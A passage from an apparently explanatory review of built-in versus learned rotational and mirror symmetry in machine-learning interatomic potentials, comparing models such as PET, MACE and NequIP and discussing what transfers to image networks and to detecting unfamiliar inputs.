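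The three studies of PET come from the laboratory that develops it, so an outside test is useful. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) checked many current models for exact symmetry. NequIP, MACE and other networks with built-in covariance scored above 0.98, mostly 1.000, while PET, Orb and a third unconstrained family scored close to zero. These scores are compatible with the findings of Domina and colleagues, because a symmetry violation can be far larger than a rounding error and still be small compared with the model's other errors. Several large models also violated mirror symmetry, including some with built-in rotational symmetry. By the reasoning of Bigi and colleagues, mirror symmetry should be the easiest to learn, since each structure has only one mirror image.

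Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), who develop potentials with built-in symmetry, review the field in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They find that designs derived from physics and designs borrowed from machine learning often reach comparable accuracy, and that the quality of any potential depends on its training data. As of late 2026, neither approach has displaced the other. Built-in covariance helps most clearly when data are scarce or exact symmetry is essential, while learned covariance is a practical alternative when data are plentiful and speed matters.

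Some methods also give an unconstrained network exact symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) lists several, such as rotating each structure to a standard orientation before the network receives it and rotating the prediction back afterwards. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not include such methods, so it is unknown whether these methods share eSEN's faster improvement.

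### What carries over to images

The lesson that transfers best is that a network often predicts an invariant quantity, such as energy, more accurately when its features stay covariant until the last step. Discarding direction at every atom loses the arrangement of the parts, just as discarding position early in a vision network loses the arrangement of a face. The image experiments of Lee, Kim and colleagues fit this pattern, since covariance helped most in an early layer and the final representation was trained for invariance.

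Image models do not benefit from built-in covariance to the same degree as models of molecules. For molecules, the output transformation g′ is known exactly and the covariance rule has no exceptions. Photographs follow such rules only approximately, since a pixel grid can be rotated exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees, so building in an exact rule can impose a false constraint. Because image classifiers can also learn covariance from data, Gruver and colleagues recommend more caution about building it in.

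A usual pose also means something different in molecular datasets than in photographs. Lawrence and colleagues found strongly preferred orientations in QM7b, another set of small molecules, and suspect that they arose when its compilers processed the data. A network that predicts energies can safely ignore these orientations. The usual pose in photographs comes from gravity and photographers' habits, and it can be informative.

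These studies also measure prediction accuracy, not the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and the two can require different designs. Learned covariance may fail on unfamiliar data, which is a reason to build covariance into a potential that chemists will use on new materials. But a detector that relies on the covariance error uses this failure to recognize unfamiliar inputs.
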